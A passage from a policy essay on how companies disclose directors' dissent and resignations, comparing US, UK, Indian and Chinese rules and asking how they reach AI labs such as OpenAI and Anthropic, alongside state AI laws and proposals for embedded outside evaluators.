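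The order helps a dissenting director because the SEC did not have to prove that HP meant to mislead anyone. It also means that a listed lab could hardly avoid disclosing a dispute over releasing a model by calling it a personal quarrel with the chief executive. But HP had kept the disagreement from investors for more than three months and faced almost no consequences, so the order does little to deter a company that would rather delay disclosure.

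### How candid are the stated reasons?

Companies almost never report that a director resigned over a disagreement. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov (2024) reviewed 54,404 Form 8-K disclosures filed by S&P 500 companies since 2016. They found 3,825 resignations, only four of which the companies attributed to a disagreement. Investors learned little even from those four disclosures, because the conflict was often already public.

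That figure probably exaggerates how much companies hide. The 3,825 include senior executives, whose disagreements a company does not have to report, and many directors retire. Large, successful companies also have fewer boardroom disputes than the struggling ones that Agrawal and Chen studied.

The investor Peter Thiel's departure from Meta's board in 2022 shows how hard it is to tell whether a director left over a disagreement. Meta's filing cited no disagreement. The press later reported that he was frustrated with the company's spending on the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project, and had said so at a board meeting shortly before leaving. Eckstein and Granov treat this as a disagreement that Meta should have disclosed. But reports at the time said Thiel wanted to focus on politics, and a director can dislike a policy without leaving because of it.

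The accounting researchers Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied many resignations in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*. Independent directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to do badly, and when they had more reputation to lose. The reasons they gave were often harmless and impossible to check. Investors seemed to doubt these reasons, since share prices fell on the news, but the fall was too small to reflect how badly the companies went on to do.

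If directors gave honest reasons for leaving, companies whose directors cited lack of time should have done better afterwards than companies whose directors cited more worrying reasons. In an earlier version of the study, Bar-Hava and colleagues found no such difference, and every category of reason was linked to more lawsuits. Some directors who cited lack of time may still have been telling the truth, because a busy person who has to give up one of five boards will probably choose the one that looks most troublesome.

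Directors have several reasons to be vague. They want other board seats, they may own shares that would fall, and they often like their colleagues. A director who resigns to warn shareholders can also be accused of abandoning them, a legal risk that Eckstein and Granov trace to two Delaware cases from 2013. In one, shareholders of Puda Coal sued three independent directors who had resigned after learning that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets. The judge let the claim proceed.

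Custom also discourages candour. When Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, left Boeing's board in March 2020, she wrote to its chief executive that she could not support "a move to lean on the federal government" for help during the pandemic. Her letter clearly objected to a decision the company had not yet carried out, which is the sort of information Item 5.02 is meant to produce. But Corporate Board Member's *When Resigning, Keep Board Discord Confidental* presented the letter as a warning to other directors, because it had drawn unwelcome attention to the whole board.

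### Britain, India and China

Other countries have tried to deal with silence in different ways.

| | What triggers disclosure | Who gives the reasons? | Who learns of them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Item 5.02 | Departure over a known disagreement | The company; the director may reply | The public |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Departure of a non-executive director with unresolved concerns | The director | The chair and the board |
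| India's listing rules | Resignation of an independent director | The director | The public, within seven days |
| China's rules on independent directors | A vote against a proposal, or an abstention | The director | The public, when the company announces the decision |

The British code is the least strict of these. Under it, companies should record a director's unresolved concerns in the minutes, and a departing director should put any such concerns in a statement for her colleagues. The statement helps the remaining directors understand her objection, but shareholders may never hear of it. Companies can also choose not to follow the code if they explain why.

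India requires more of a resigning director, who must give detailed reasons and confirm that there are no other material ones. She can still write "personal reasons", but if she is leaving because of a dispute over the accounts, that confirmation is false.

Only China's rule covers a director who stays on the board. She must explain a dissenting vote, including any risks she sees, and the company must publish her opinion along with the board's decision. Jiang and colleagues found that outsiders acted on such votes under earlier rules, which is the best available evidence for publishing dissent. But publication may lead directors to settle their differences before the vote, so outsiders may see fewer objections than directors had.

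### Which AI labs do the rules reach?

Item 5.02 has covered Anthropic since it listed in November 2026. When Jay Kreps left its board in May of that year, the company was still private and outsiders had to guess at his reasons. If a director left today and Anthropic reported no disagreement, that would be some evidence that there was none, because knowingly omitting one would break the law.

The item does not cover the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because they are not directors. If a trustee resigned because Anthropic had ignored the Trust's advice, the company would not have to report it under the item. Public shareholders could also do little with news of a director's disagreement, because they could sell their shares but have too few votes to keep her on the board.

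Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are also listed. But a listed company has to report director changes only on its own board, according to SEC staff guidance in Deloitte's *Exchange Act Form 8-K*. Alphabet would have to report a resignation from its own board, but not one from the board of its subsidiary Google DeepMind.

The foreign rules apply to hardly any leading lab. The UK code applies to companies listed in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters but is not listed. China's rule covers companies listed on the mainland exchanges, but Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest AI developers, are listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, but foreign companies like it do not file Form 8-K.

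The largest gap in coverage is OpenAI, to which Item 5.02 did not apply in November 2023. If it had, the company would probably have had to describe its disagreement with Helen Toner within four business days of learning that she was leaving, and to publish any reply she sent. Even if she had sent nothing, OpenAI would still have had to give its own version. Instead, the public waited six months for her account.

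A share offering would fill only part of this gap. OpenAI Group PBC would be the listed company, and the OpenAI Foundation would remain a nonprofit outside the rule. If one of the nine shared directors left the for-profit's board over a disagreement, the company would have to report it. But Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so if either resigned in protest, Item 5.02 would not require OpenAI to explain why.

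### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's main public commitments about its boards are in the agreements that allowed its restructuring in October 2025. The agreements give the Safety and Security Committee strong powers and entitle the two states' attorneys general to certain information.

| Event | What OpenAI must tell the states |
| --- | --- |
| A material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice to California |
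| A material change to the contract behind the committee's approval right | A prompt copy to California |
| A change of control at the for-profit, a change to its mission, weaker rights for the Foundation to appoint directors, or a headquarters outside California | 21 days' written notice to California |
| A significant change in corporate governance | Advance notice to Delaware |
| The committee orders a delay | Nothing specific |
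| A Foundation director resigns over safety | Nothing specific |

None of the 28 clauses in the California Attorney General's memorandum mentions a director's dissent or resignation. If Christiano left, the state would presumably notice, because OpenAI would be one Foundation-only director short. But the memorandum sets no deadline for replacing him and does not require an explanation of his departure. Delaware requires notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News, and that requirement might cover his departure, but a resignation in protest rarely comes with advance notice.

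The memorandum also requires senior people from the for-profit to be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. It does not require this of the safety committee, whose members would know most about a dispute over a model. Kolter or Christiano could still write to the attorney general on their own initiative.

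Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay has since weakened that argument. But the testimony came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and nothing in the agreement would have required OpenAI to disclose the requests.

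OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit, must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which could lead to more disclosure. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. However, the for-profit writes the report itself, and the memorandum does not require the report to cover the committee's decisions or any disagreement among directors.

### Do the new AI laws cover boards?

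California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring AI labs to disclose disagreements among their directors. According to a California State Assembly committee's summary, the law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, so a lab may have to explain what its safety committee does. The lab does not have to report how the committee voted or why a member left.

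SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding. If a lab wrote in its framework that it would publish every delay its safety committee ordered, it would face penalties for failing to do so. The risk of penalties also gives labs a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 was narrower than its older, voluntary one. The old framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

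New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties concern models and procedures, so a director's resignation would matter under them only if it followed an incident the lab already had to report.

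The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Neither commitment requires a lab to report a director's dissent.

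California may soon go further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November for compulsory outside testing, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order a dangerous model shut down. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI asked the governor for shutdown controls and independent audits after the break-in at Hugging Face. The headline recommendations don't mention directors, but wider incident reporting could naturally include resignations over safety.

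### Publishing what the safety committee does

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain published the most developed proposal about an AI lab's board. The coalition wants OpenAI's annual report to show when and how the safety committee delayed models or required safeguards, what it knew before the Hugging Face break-in, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The coalition also asks for the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers and figures on the committee's staff and budget.

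The coalition also proposes that OpenAI describe how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties, including actual incidents and the decisions that followed. This is the closest anyone has come to asking an AI lab to disclose boardroom disagreements.

With this information, outsiders could judge whether the committee was a real check. They could also better interpret Christiano's interviews, since his call for a pause would mean something different if his committee often ordered delays than if it never did.

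The danger of publicity is that managers might bring the committee fewer doubtful results, and members might avoid formal orders that would become news. Members could instead request more data, which has often delayed models without a formal order.

OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing each decision and the main reason for it after the model's release, while keeping the discussion private. It could also count informal requests that caused a delay. Kolter has already disclosed some of this under oath without obvious harm to the committee. Details of an unfixed security flaw should stay secret for longer, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of delays.

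### Reporting dissent to a regulator

Eckstein and Granov propose stricter rules for all listed companies. They want the SEC to specify what a company must disclose when a director resigns, apply the same duty to senior executives, inspect companies' compliance and impose larger penalties. They would also protect directors who resign in good faith to alert shareholders or regulators.

Such changes would have made HP's three-month delay more expensive, but they would not apply to OpenAI while it is private. Nobody appears to have proposed that an AI lab report a director's dissent, or a resignation over safety, to the officials who oversee AI. This is the clearest gap in the current proposals, because California's attorney general already supervises the Foundation and could receive such a report confidentially.

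The usual objection is that directors would stop disagreeing openly if a "no" vote were reported to the state. A board might postpone votes until everyone agreed, or press a departing member to cite her health. But a confidential report would be much less intimidating than the publication China requires, and the duty to report could cover only resignations and formal votes on training or releasing a model. Directors could then argue as freely as before in discussion. The only change would be that they could not withhold a final, recorded objection from the official responsible for the charity.

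The stronger objection is that the official might be unable to act on the report, since a director's worry may not involve a breach of any law. Early notice of a split on the safety committee would be far more useful if California adopted the proposed shutdown power.

### A written right to speak

No lab, legislator or campaign group seems to have proposed a written right for directors to criticise their lab. The open letter "A Right to Warn" asked for a similar right for employees. OpenAI's outside evaluators now have a limited version of this right. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let it describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

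*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

A similar clause could let a director say, without revealing confidential facts, that she disagreed with a safety decision or that the lab had stopped her from explaining why. Delaware law probably allows much of this already. The main benefit of publishing the clause would be that outsiders could find her silence mildly reassuring.

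A clause that lets a director criticise the lab publicly might make her colleagues speak less freely around her, and the majority might have to argue each decision twice. Limiting the clause to final decisions on safety would keep her colleagues' remarks and tentative opinions private. The people who control her seat could still remove her, so a lab that wanted outsiders to trust the clause would also have to promise to explain any removal.

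### Giving outside evaluators access

Far more people have proposed access for outside evaluators than rights for directors. In September 2026, the leaders of several labs called for "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which the evaluators would try to confirm or refute in public reports. Apollo warned that this might achieve little if the findings had little influence on development decisions.

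On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo are to work at OpenAI for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations and its decision to start the programme without being forced to.

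Evaluators could give part-time directors information that does not depend on management, which Toner and McCauley said they had lacked. Financial auditing has a well-tested arrangement for this. The auditor of an American listed company reports to a committee of independent directors, who choose the auditor and can question it without managers present. A lab's evaluators likewise need to report directly to its safety committee, particularly on findings they cannot publish.

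Under the Apollo agreement, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but the public still does not learn what the employees said. A director who heard that information could question the managers responsible and, if necessary, ask the committee to stop a release.

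Directors may be more guarded if evaluators attend their meetings, but separate sessions would avoid this. Employees may also be more guarded with evaluators who report to directors. That problem is harder to solve, because an engineer who admits a mistake to an evaluator may find that the board hears of it before her manager does. Financial auditors face the same difficulty and rely partly on records they can check themselves, which is a good reason to give a lab's evaluators access to training logs as well as interviews.
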